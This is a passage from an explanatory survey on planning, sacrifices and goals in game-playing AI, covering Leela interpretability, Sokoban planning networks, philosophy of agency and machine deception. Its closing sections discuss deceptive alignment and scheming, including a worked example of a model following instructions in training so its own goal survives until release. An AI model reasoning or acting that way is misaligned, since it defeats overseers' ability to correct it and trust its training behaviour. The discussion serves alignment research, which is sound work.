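Even seven plies is short compared with a positional sacrifice. In "Risky rooks", AlphaZero took ten moves to get ahead on material after giving up a rook for a knight, and Stockfish had many possible replies. The methods used on Leela need a puzzle with one clear line, so that researchers know which future squares to examine. None of these studies traced a long positional sacrifice. A network might make one without representing the later moves, just by giving a high value to positions where the enemy queen has no escape.

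### Longer plans in Sokoban

Researchers have found longer plans in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Sokoban has no material to give up, but a player may have to push a box the long way round because the short route is blocked.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network that learns to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without search or an explicit model of the game's rules. Its memory carries over from one step to the next, and it runs its three layers three times before each step. It solves more levels if it gets extra time before moving, which suggests planning but doesn't prove it.

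Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that a program plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to predict, for each square of an 8-by-8 board, which way the program would next push a box off that square, if at all. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the researchers made the program wait for five steps, so the program was apparently improving its plan while it waited.

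The researchers then tried to change the plan. They designed 200 levels in which a box had a short and a long route to a target, and the program normally took the short one. They changed the program's activations to represent that no box would be pushed along the short route and that the first push would be towards the long one. Depending on the layer they changed, the program then solved the level by the long route 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes of similar size. The probes of OpenAI Five's memory could predict an attack on a tower, but nobody had changed the memory to see whether the attack changed.

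The evidence that the program evaluates its plans comes mainly from examples. In one, the predicted route first runs through an obstacle and then changes to a longer one that works. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain how such a change can happen. They studied a DRC network trained on 10-by-10 boards and found that it stores its plan in *path channels*, sets of activations that each represent movement in one direction:

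1. The network marks possible first pushes next to the boxes and last pushes next to the targets.
2. It extends these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Where a path meets an obstacle, the activation becomes negative. The negative value spreads back along the path and erases its last few steps, so another route can take over.
4. When paths conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

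This is much closer to a search than Leela Zero's shortcut for ladders.

Some path channels represent moves more than ten steps away, which helps when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second box's direction until the first has passed, and a short-term channel then takes over. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

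They also made the weights that extend the paths 1.4 times as large, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. It must have learned a procedure that works over longer distances than those in its training. But Sokoban has no opponent, whereas a plan in chess has to allow for the opponent's replies. DRC's activations are also arranged in the same grid as the board, which makes it easy to build a path square by square.

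### Winning moves that the last layer drops

A network may look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2026) found this in the same Leela network Jenner and colleagues studied.

They used a method called the *logit lens*, which shows what move a network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. Leela normally sends the activations from its last layer to a final component, the policy head, which turns them into move probabilities. The researchers set everything that the later layers would add to zero, kept the rescaling between layers, and sent the result to the policy head. This gave them a separate policy for each layer, and they played these policies against one another:

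| Layers used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None, only the encoded position | 351 |
| 1 | 609 |
| 6 | 993 |
| 11 | 1,082 |
| 13 | 1,356 |
| 14 | 1,670 |
| All 15 | 2,268 |

The preferred move can change several times from layer to layer. In one puzzle that Leela solves with a knight sacrifice, the policy favoured a losing queen check after 10 layers and a quiet rook move after 13. The probability of the knight sacrifice rose from 28% after 13 layers to 49% after 14 and 88% in the final output.

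For other puzzles, the policy from an earlier layer finds the solution but the final output doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these puzzles *forgotten* and found them in four more Leela networks.

In the general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones. A puzzle counts as a sacrifice if the player's material balance drops below its starting value at some point in the solution. The paper's other figures imply that about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles were forgotten. If so, Leela's final output failed on about 10% of the sacrifice puzzles that at least one layer had solved, more than three times the rate for other puzzles (about 3%).

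The researchers also used filters like those of Jenner and colleagues to collect a larger set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, of which 87.3% involve a sacrifice. That figure is less useful for measuring how often Leela rejects sacrifices, because the filters favour puzzles with sacrifices. More than three quarters of the correct moves in this set are checks, and a similar share are captures, but 68.3% of the moves Leela chooses instead are quiet.

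The researchers repeated the three tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. This suggests that the earlier layers looked ahead and didn't find the right move by luck. The probe identified the third ply in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so the change came in the final step before the policy head.

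In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's own value function also gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy network's final choice. A one-ply search comparing the two moves would therefore have found the correct one in almost every case.

### Steering against safety

Since Leela tended to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers gave too much weight to safety. To measure this, they used terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as the safety of the player's own king and the threats from the opponent. For each layer, they calculated how much a term c would change on average if Leela chose its move from that layer's policy:

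Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where π(m) is the probability of move m. Suppose a quiet move improves king safety by 10 units and a sacrifice worsens it by 40. A layer that gives them probabilities of 70% and 30% scores 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5. If the next layer gives them 90% and 10%, it scores +5, so it has shifted towards safety. Across ordinary positions, early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

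To test whether this shift caused the errors, the researchers used *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to a network's activations to push its output in a chosen direction. They calculated which change in the activations would most increase the final policy's preference for a safety term, averaged it over positions from ordinary games, and pushed the activations the opposite way. Steering worked best when they applied it after the 14th layer to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, with a vector half as long as the average activation there.

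This raised the solve rate on the general set from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the same setting, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles in the larger forgotten set. The researchers had not used those puzzles to choose the setting, so this is good evidence that a preference for safety contributed to the errors.

It is less clear that steering only restores answers from earlier layers. In the general set, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Puzzles are unusually likely to reward aggressive moves, so making Leela bolder should help even where it hasn't found the solution. With steering, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. Changing some other chess concepts also improved the results, although the concepts most directly related to safety had the largest and most consistent effects.

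### Why the training target is not to blame

Leela's policy network is trained to match the share of visits that a search gives each move. If that search also favored the quiet moves, the network's choice of them would simply reflect its training. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. By the standard used in training, the policy after 14 layers was better than the final policy in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles.

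The training target would therefore have corrected these errors if the positions had come up in self-play, but they probably never did. Training lowers the average error over the positions that do come up. If quiet moves are usually better in similar-looking positions, a general preference for them reduces that average, even though it is wrong in a few rare positions. Overall, the last layer adds about 600 Elo points to the policy from the layer before.

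With enough search, the full engine also solves the forgotten puzzles, just as AlphaGo's search settled on move 37 despite the move's low prior. However, it needs more simulations with the final layer's priors than with those from the layer before. The final layer's priors do help the search on puzzles which that layer solves. Without search, the policy network cannot recover a sacrifice that its final layer has dropped.

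## When is it right to call a program patient or deceptive? The debate from 1971 to 2026

Words such as "patient" and "deceptive" normally describe people, and they may not fit a program that plays whichever move scores best. Perolat and colleagues use "deception" and "bluffing" for DeepNash's moves in Stratego, but add that the behaviour "is described in a way a human observer might naturally interpret it". Philosophers have argued since 1971 about whether such a description can also be true of the machine, and their main example at first was a chess computer.

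### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, compares three ways of predicting the computer's next move, which he calls stances:

- *Physical stance.* The observer traces the electricity through the circuits. This would work in principle but take an absurd amount of labour, so people use it mainly for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer won't respond.
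- *Design stance.* The observer follows the program's instructions and assumes that the machine works as designed.
- *Intentional stance.* The observer treats the machine as a rational player, works out what information and goals it ought to have, and predicts the move that best serves those goals.

By 1971, the best chess computers were already so complex that even their designers could not predict their moves from the program, so an opponent did better to ask what a good player would do. This method, called the intentional stance, can fail even when nothing has broken, because it assumes that the design is good. For example, anyone who expected KataGo to play the best move would have wrongly predicted that it would save its ring of stones.

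Dennett did not claim that the computer really had beliefs. An opponent could take the intentional stance towards it, a programmer the design stance and a repairer the physical stance, without contradiction. He called the machine's rationality "pinched and artificial" because it could only play chess.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, goes further and argues that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. He denies that this makes everything a believer. One could say that a lectern stays where it is because it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes that it is already there, but this predicts nothing about the lectern that people didn't already know. With a chess computer, the stance narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen, and anyone can check whether the computer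 plays one of them.

Dennett (1991) wrote *Real Patterns* partly to defend this position. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it. For example, listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form black bars with a few misprints, describing the bars and listing the misprints takes fewer bits.

Dennett imagines a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. To predict its next move from the rule, an observer would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who knew that it was playing chess could just look for White's best move. Dennett also accepts that two descriptions can both fit the same behaviour well, even if they sometimes lead to different predictions, and that there may be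 no deeper fact that settles which is correct.

### Does it matter how the program finds the move?

The philosopher John Searle thought that successful prediction showed nothing about understanding. In "I Married a Computer", a 1999 review in The New York Review of Books, he imagines a man in a locked room who doesn't know how to play chess. The man receives symbols that stand for positions, looks up in a rule book which symbols to send back as moves, and wins games. He understands nothing about chess, and Searle concludes that Deep Blue didn't either. He argues that the symbols meant nothing to the computer and could just as well have stood for baseball plays or dance steps.

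Dennett had answered an earlier version of this argument, about Chinese instead of chess, in a 1982 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books. He argued that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man and rule book, just as a person enjoys a pizza although no single part of the person does. Searle replied that the whole system, like the man, has no way of attaching meaning to the symbols. He added that identical behaviour doesn't settle the matter, because a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull a train at the same speed while working quite differently.

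Searle's argument, if correct, applies equally to every program, including AlphaZero and the pawn-grabbing programs of the 1970s. We therefore can't use it to decide whether "patient" describes AlphaZero better than it describes those earlier programs.

Ned Block's objection is more useful here, because it depends on how a particular machine produces its behaviour. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour and replies by looking up the next line. It could talk as well as a person, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking in advance. He makes the same point with a man who seems to be a genius until people learn that he is playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

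Block's hypothetical machine might have to store 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later response to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself shows that it lacks intelligence, so nobody needs to look inside.

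Dennett's *True Believers* partly answers this kind of worry. A simple thermostat could control a water tank as easily as a heater, so its "belief" that the room is cold is hardly about the room. A device with many ways of sensing and acting fits far fewer interpretations and needs much more complicated internal workings. Success in a wide range of situations is therefore evidence about what happens inside. This holds for real chess programs, which can't store an answer for every position, even if it doesn't hold for Block's imaginary machine.

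Kasparov faced this problem in 1996, when Deep Blue offered him a pawn. He might have made the same offer himself, because taking the pawn broke up Black's pawns and left Black's king somewhat exposed, and he sensed that White would probably win the pawn back. Deep Blue had calculated that White would. Kasparov wondered whether a move's intelligence depends on who or what makes it.

Once Kasparov knew how Deep Blue had chosen the move, he could exploit the usual weaknesses of computers in the rest of the match. At one point he slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening. Deep Blue couldn't relate the new position to similar ones in its database, and it failed to find a good plan. Long-term judgement and deep calculation could each explain the pawn offer, but they led to different expectations about later games.

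### What "patient" adds to a sacrificed pawn

AlphaZero let Stockfish take a pawn on move 8 of "Risky rooks". An observer taking the intentional stance would say that AlphaZero wants to win and thinks restricting Black's pieces is worth more than a pawn. The observer would then expect AlphaZero to keep restricting them rather than rush to win the pawn back, and to give up more material if that helped, and it did both.

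From the design stance, AlphaZero played the move because its search visited that move most, and the search did so mainly because the resulting positions had high value estimates. This better explains how the program chose, but it is little help in predicting the next ten moves unless someone runs the program.

"Patient" fairly summarises the first description if it means only that AlphaZero doesn't hurry. But the word usually also implies putting up with waiting, or resisting the temptation to take something smaller now. AlphaZero has no such temptation, because its estimate already includes everything the pawn contributes to winning, and nothing else in the program favours keeping it.

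Economists mean less by "patient" and apply it to anyone who gives later rewards nearly as much weight as immediate ones. AlphaZero trained without discounting later rewards, so in this sense it is perfectly patient, whether it is capturing a pawn or giving one up. The word then describes AlphaZero's training objective rather than anything special about the sacrifice.

A program could be tempted only if parts of it disagreed. The last layer of Leela's policy network sometimes drops a winning sacrifice that ranked first at an earlier layer, but the earlier ranking is more like a provisional answer than an urge. The disagreement also doesn't show patience, which means turning down a quick gain for a slower one, because Leela's errors came partly from too much caution.

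A complete engine comes closer to patience when its search overrides its policy network, because two of its components then favour different moves. The network might strongly favour a capture, for example, while the search selects a slower plan. But the network may favour the capture only because captures are usually good in similar positions. To show temptation, researchers would need to compare pairs of positions in which the same gain comes immediately or several moves later, and find that the network favours the immediate gain even when taking it makes a win less likely.

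### Formal tests of agency

Researchers have since turned parts of Dennett's idea into mathematics. Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A *device* description maps inputs directly to outputs, while an *agent* description names a goal and derives the outputs from it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent from its behaviour alone:

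P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) · P(agent) / [P(moves | agent) · P(agent) + P(moves | device) · P(device)]

Orseau and colleagues tried this on objects moving around a small grid. In chess, the device description might be a fixed rule for capturing material, and the agent description might be "plays to win". Suppose both are equally likely at first. If the agent description gives each of ten observed moves a probability of 0.7 and the device description gives each 0.5, the odds become 1.4^10, or about 29 to 1, in favour of the agent description.

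A table that listed the right move for every position would predict even better. But if the starting probabilities favour short descriptions, a table that large starts with a probability close to zero. Dennett's test for real patterns favours short descriptions in much the same way. This would not satisfy Block, because his look-up machine would score exactly as well as a thinking system that behaved identically.

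In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues (2022) instead define agents causally, roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Whether AlphaZero qualifies depends on how much of the system one includes. Suppose the rules changed so that the first player to lose every piece won. A frozen policy network would play the same moves as before. With search, the program could find short wins under the new rules, but its value estimates would still come from ordinary chess. Further training could adapt both the policy and the value estimates, as it did when Tomašev and colleagues let AlphaZero capture its own pieces.

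Other researchers treat agency as a matter of degree. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) measure how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal, with some randomness, than by assuming every action is equally likely. For a single choice between two moves, a program that always picks the better one scores 1 bit, one that picks it 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits, and one that picks at random scores 0.

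On the last betting round in poker, against an equilibrium opponent, a player with a losing hand earns the same on average by bluffing as by checking. Knowing that the program's goal is to win chips therefore doesn't help predict which it will do. This measure gives the decision a score of 0, even though the program's strong hands would earn less without such bluffs.

### Is a bluff deception?

Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, define deception in a way that doesn't require a program to be conscious. One agent deceives another about a statement if three conditions hold:

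1. It intentionally causes the other agent to believe the statement.
2. The statement is false.
3. It does not believe the statement itself.

On this account, an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true and would act differently if it had observed the statement to be false. It intends an effect if that effect is its reason for acting, which means roughly that some other action would be at least as good if the effect were guaranteed anyway.

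Suppose a program playing first in Kuhn's three-card game bets with the jack, and the opponent holds the queen. The statement "the first player has the king" is false, and the program doesn't act as though it were true, since it plays the king differently. It is less clear that the opponent believes the statement. The king and the jack were equally likely before the bet, and an equilibrium bet raises the probability of the king to 75%. An opponent who was certain of the card would always fold to a king and always call a jack. The equilibrium opponent calls a third of the time because they are uncertain, and 75% is the right estimate.

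The program's intention is doubtful too. In equilibrium, checking the jack is as good as betting it, so the fold can't make betting the better choice. Taken literally, the definition therefore doesn't count the textbook bluff as deception.

The result changes if the opponent always folds the queen. This opponent does act as though the first player had the king. Betting the jack now loses half a chip on average, while checking loses one, and the folds account for the whole difference. A program that learned to bluff more often against this player would meet all three conditions.

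DeepNash's bluff with a Scout meets more of the definition than the equilibrium poker bluff does. When the Scout chased a Colonel, the human opponent attacked the Scout with the Spy, which makes sense only if the piece was the Marshal. By this definition, the opponent therefore had a false belief, and DeepNash's input included the piece's true identity.

It is harder to establish whether DeepNash caused the belief intentionally, because it might have chased the Colonel for some other reason. Researchers could test this by marking the Scout as already revealed in the network's input. If DeepNash then stopped chasing, the opponent's ignorance would be at least part of the reason for the original chase. If DeepNash kept chasing, "bluff" would describe only how the move looked to the opponent, which is consistent with Perolat and colleagues' caveat.

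The definition also applies to the dispute over Cicero's honesty. By this definition, a promise that Cicero breaks only because its plan has changed isn't deception, because Cicero acted as though the promise was true when making it.

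## What patience within a game shows about patience outside it: the argument from 2019 to 2026

AlphaZero was perfectly patient in the economist's sense, but only until the end of a game. Its return included nothing from later games, and the returns of Libratus and Pluribus included nothing from later hands. Some researchers worry that a future AI system could be patient in a much wider sense, behaving well throughout training to gain power afterwards. To judge whether game-playing programs are evidence for this, it helps to know what training does when a game ends.

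### Where the return stops

Training assigns zero value to everything after a game's last move, so later games can't affect how a program values its moves in the current one.

Suppose a program plays two games in a row against the same opponent. In the first, it can play normally or try a dubious opening that shows how the opponent defends. The dubious opening makes a win in game one less likely and a win in game two more likely:

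| | Chance of winning game one | Chance of winning game two | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal opening | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Dubious opening | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

If each game has its own return, the dubious opening is worth 0.3 and the alternative 0.5, so training makes the dubious opening less likely. The extra wins in game two reinforce only the moves made in game two. If both games share one return, the dubious opening is worth 1.2 and the alternative 1.0, so training can favour the dubious opening. With a discount factor δ between the games, the dubious opening is better if 0.3 + 0.9δ > 0.5 + 0.5δ, which means δ > 0.5.

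Something must also carry over from one game to the next, such as the program's memory of the first game or a change in the opponent. If nothing does, game two is worth 0.5 either way and the dubious opening only loses games. AlphaZero's training had neither a shared return nor a memory of earlier games, so no update could favour losing one game to win the next. A program might still pick up such a habit by accident, since it uses the same weights for every position. But the habit would make it win less often, and further training would tend to remove it.

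### Selection between programs

Some training methods also select among whole programs. AlphaStar's league determined which opponents each agent played, but the agent's reward still came only from the current game.

Copying the most successful programs is different, because it can favour behaviour that the reward for a single step discourages. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

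| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| It cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so only the immediate reward counted. With ordinary training, the agents learned to defect, as intended.

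The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the discount factor was still 0. An agent that had cooperated on the previous step tended to have a higher reward, so it was more likely to be copied.

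This happened even with a replacement after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, which raises its current reward. The same correlation affected one method with no selection between agents. In three of five runs, an agent that learned a separate value for each action kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. A discount factor of 0 therefore does not guarantee that a program will ignore the future.

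Moving each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step mostly solved the problem, because another agent then received the benefit of its cooperation. But with ten agents and replacement after every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. This method also worked poorly in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests change faster.

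In all these cases, an earlier choice had a lasting effect on the environment. A new game of chess starts from the same position whatever happened in the last one, so selection between chess programs cannot act on such effects unless the opponents learn from game to game.

### Agents that pay for a better second attempt

Researchers have also deliberately extended the return beyond a single episode. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained networks on *trials*, each made up of several episodes in the same unfamiliar environment. The network kept its memory between episodes and lost it only at the end of the trial. Training maximised the total discounted reward over the whole trial.

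One task was to find a target in a maze that stayed the same across the episodes of a trial. The agent gained 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 for every step. The best strategy was to explore the maze efficiently in the first episode, then go straight to the target in later ones. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this kind of training, called *meta-reinforcement learning*, thus rewards early exploration without a separate bonus.

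Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the idea to Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The model had up to three attempts at each task, always from the same starting position, and the trial ended when it succeeded. After a failed attempt, it wrote a reflection that it could read during the next one. The return for an action at step t of attempt n was

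G = g_t⁽ⁿ⁾ + Σ_{m>n} δ^(m−n) g_0⁽ᵐ⁾

Here g_t⁽ⁿ⁾ is the return from the rest of the current attempt, g_0⁽ᵐ⁾ is the whole return from a later attempt m, and δ is the discount between attempts, which the researchers set to 0.6. For comparison, they trained the same model with the same learning algorithm on separate attempts:

| Task | Return covers | Solved on first attempt | Within two attempts | Within three |
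|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | one attempt | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | three attempts | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | one attempt | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop | three attempts | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |
| Sokoban | one attempt | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | three attempts | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |

In MineSweeper, where the player has to work out which squares hide mines, the agent with the longer return did worse on its first attempt and much better by the third. The same happened in Webshop, a simulated shopping site. If a success counts as 1 and there is no discount within an attempt, the longer return in MineSweeper works out at

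0.441 + 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.36 × 0.080 = 0.60

for the agent trained on it, and 0.54 for the other agent. Each agent was therefore better by the measure it had trained on. In Sokoban there was no early loss. The whole board is visible, so a first attempt has less hidden information to find.

This fits the idea that patience extends as far as the return does, but practice may explain part of the early loss. Jiang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of attempts per update. One agent used all 24 as first attempts, while the other made only 8 first attempts and used the rest as second and third attempts, so it had less practice at starting from nothing. The reflections also helped with later attempts, whether or not the first had gathered much information. A cleaner test would keep the reflections and the three attempts but set δ to 0. If first attempts then improved and later ones got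 worse, the longer return would be responsible.

### When the longer return isn't enough

Training an agent on its total reward over several episodes makes an early sacrifice worth learning, but the training may still fail to find it. Norman and Clune (2023) showed this in *First-Explore, then Exploit* with a simple task. An agent chooses between several levers 100 times. The first lever always pays 0.5. Averaged together, the others pay 0, but the best of them usually pays more than 0.5, so the agent should try them and then keep pulling the best one.

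Four of five agents trained with the method of Duan and colleagues learned to pull only the first lever, for a total of exactly 50. Early in training, an agent doesn't use what it finds, so trying other levers lowers its total and training teaches it to stop trying them. After that, it can't learn to use a better lever. When the first lever gave a reward of 0, exploring didn't lower the total, and the same method worked well.

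The two-game example has the same problem. A program that can't yet use what it learned about the opponent wins game two only half the time, so the dubious opening earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, less than the 1.0 from playing normally. Training could remove the dubious opening before the program learns to benefit from it.

Norman and Clune avoided this by training two policies, one to explore and one to score. They rewarded the exploring policy only for how much it improved the other policy's next episode, so its own losses didn't reduce its reward. After training, they tested how many episodes of exploration gave the highest total. The combined agent averaged 127.7 with the levers, compared with 56.1 for the earlier method.

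It also did well in a maze with three reward locations. Each location had a 30% chance of paying +1 and otherwise paid −1, so a first visit lost 0.4 on average. Agents trained with two of the three earlier methods learned to stay where they were. The new agent's total fell at first, then rose to an average of 0.47, while perfect play would earn at most 0.64. But the agent accepted early losses partly because the researchers had separated exploration from scoring and chosen when to switch.

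### Steering an opponent that learns

A player can also accept an early loss to change how another player behaves. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, studied this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players lose 1 point if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses 3. Whatever the opponent does, a player loses one point less in that round by defecting.

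The opponent was a simple learner that adjusted its strategy after every episode to improve its own score. The researchers' agent, M-FOS, was trained to maximise its total score over 100 such episodes, so it could gain from changing what the opponent learned. M-FOS began with tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move and so rewards cooperation. Once the opponent cooperated often enough, M-FOS alternated between open defection and a strategy that made cooperation worthwhile for the opponent but gave M-FOS most of the benefit.

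M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round. The learner averaged −2.14, worse than it would have scored if both had always defected. LOLA, an earlier method that looks only one learning step ahead, averaged −1.30 against the same learner. Because M-FOS counted rewards from later episodes, it could give up points while it trained the learner, then exploit the behavior it had trained. The learner had no comparable reason to resist. When two M-FOS agents played each other, they mostly cooperated and averaged −1.01.

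In these games M-FOS could see the opponent's exact strategy. Lu and colleagues also tested it in a small coin-collecting game, where it saw only how the opponent had played, and it again finished far ahead. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extends the idea to language models and finds that they can also influence how another model learns in repeated games.

Pluribus lacked this behaviour, as it never gave up chips to change what opponents would expect in later hands. M-FOS shows that such behaviour can be learned when the return covers the later episodes.

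### From sacrifice to scheming

The worry that AI systems might behave well only during training involves a longer delay, because the payoff comes after training ends. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), where they consider a trained model that chooses its actions to achieve a goal of its own, which may differ from what training rewards. They call such a model *deceptively aligned* if it knows enough about the training objective to look better suited to it than it is.

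Deception of this kind makes sense for a model only if its goal concerns what happens after the next update to its weights. The model must also understand that training would change it if it openly pursued that goal, and it must expect that threat to end eventually.

Suppose a model could gain one unit towards a goal on each of 100 training tasks by ignoring its instructions, but training would then remove the goal. If it follows instructions, it gains nothing during training and 1,000 units after its release. This resembles a chess sacrifice, except that the later gain counts only towards the model's own goal, whereas the win AlphaZero gets after giving up a pawn is part of the return used to train it.

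Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines *scheming* as performing well in training in order to gain power later. It distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is the unit that seems natural, such as a game or a conversation. The *incentivised episode* is the period over which training pushes the model to do well. In the experiment by Krueger and colleagues, the intended unit was a single step, but selection between agents made effects on later steps matter too.

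A schemer needs a goal that reaches beyond the incentivised episode. Carlsmith considers two ways a model could acquire one:

- *Independently of the training game.* The model might simply come to care about some result in the world, with no limit on when it happens.
- *Because of the training game.* Training might favour a long-term goal because a model that has one performs well in order to protect it. If good performance is a useful route to power, very many goals would have this effect.

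The zero at the end of an episode doesn't rule out either of these. It removes the dubious opening from the two-game example because that opening lowers the return from game one, but scheming doesn't have to lower the return. A scheming model gives up progress towards its own goal while scoring as high as a model that wants to do the task, and the reward can't favour one over the other if they behave identically in training.

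Game programs don't throw one game to win another because the return they are trained to maximize covers only a single game. But this can't show that a trained model has no goals beyond the episode.

### What games can teach about planning and goals

Game programs make one part of the scheming argument more plausible, because they learned to plan without anyone teaching them the steps. The Generals.io agent, trained only on wins and losses, learned to sacrifice units to capture castles that would make up for the loss much later. The Sokoban networks learned to represent routes more than ten moves long. If a final reward can produce such planning, a model could become capable of a long deception without being trained to deceive.

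The evidence that AI systems can carry out long plans no longer depends on games, because the language-model agents of 2026 can complete some tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The game results alone leave room for doubt, since a program trained on one game might have a large collection of reliable patterns rather than a general ability to plan. KataGo, for example, beats every human player in ordinary games, yet it misjudges a ring of stones a few moves before losing it.

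The argument about goals is harder to settle. A chess program that tries to win the current game and one that tries to win as many games as possible would play the same moves in training, because no move affects the next game. We therefore can't tell from the training record which goal a program has. People who worry about scheming conclude that a goal might be broader than the training that produced it.

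For AlphaZero the two descriptions hardly differ, because its network receives one board and nothing in its input could represent a later game. A language model can read that it is in training, or that it will do other work next month, so the difference could affect what it does. A direct test would train a language model on single games, then tell it that it is in a two-game match where losing the first game makes the second easier. If it often lost the first game on purpose, its goal would extend beyond the single-game return it was trained on. If it always tried to win the first game, that would be some evidence that its goal, like its training, was limited to single games.

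### How far a board game resembles the world

Several features of games make it risky to draw conclusions about scheming from them.

The rules of chess never change, so a program that has learned what a trapped queen is worth can rely on that in every game. The situation after a model's release might differ from anything in training. One reply is that modern agents train on many tasks and sometimes cope with new ones. After training on four kinds of household task in a text simulation, the agent of Jiang and colleagues succeeded at a fifth kind 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for an agent trained on single attempts. But the fifth kind was much like the other four and took place in the same simulated world.

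AlphaZero's search also has a perfect simulator, which always gives the correct position after a move, even if AlphaZero misjudges who is winning. A schemer would have to guess how its developers would respond to something they had never seen it do. MuZero, which learned its own model of the game, and Ataraxos, which plans around hidden pieces, show that planning doesn't require perfect information. But both trained with a simulator and could test their predictions against what happened next.

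Repetition may be the most important difference. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, so training could correct sacrifices that usually failed. A model can't get the same practice at gaining power after training, because that payoff never arrives during training. Scheming would therefore have to come from general reasoning about an unfamiliar situation. Supporters of the scheming argument accept this but reply that a model wouldn't need practice if it could work out the plan from what it already knew about AI development. AlphaZero's sacrifices are still weak evidence for scheming, because they came from a kind of learning that a schemer couldn't use.

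A game also has a known end, so a player can judge a sacrifice by whether it leads to a win before then. A schemer outside a game would have to decide for itself when it had waited long enough. Kramár and colleagues' exploiting agent in Diplomacy could wait for the right moment without knowing when the game would end, but only because its designers gave it a rule for when to betray its partners.

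A chess program can only make moves on the board, and no move copies its weights, misleads its developers or changes how they train it. So AlphaZero's long sacrifices don't show that it would deceive people if it could, and the fact that it never tried to influence its own training isn't evidence of restraint.

Together, these differences make the games fairly good evidence about learned planning but very poor evidence about goals. Agents such as M-FOS come closer to the scheming case because their early behaviour changes how another system learns, but the reward for the later exploitation was still part of their training objective.

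### Does training on games carry over to language models?

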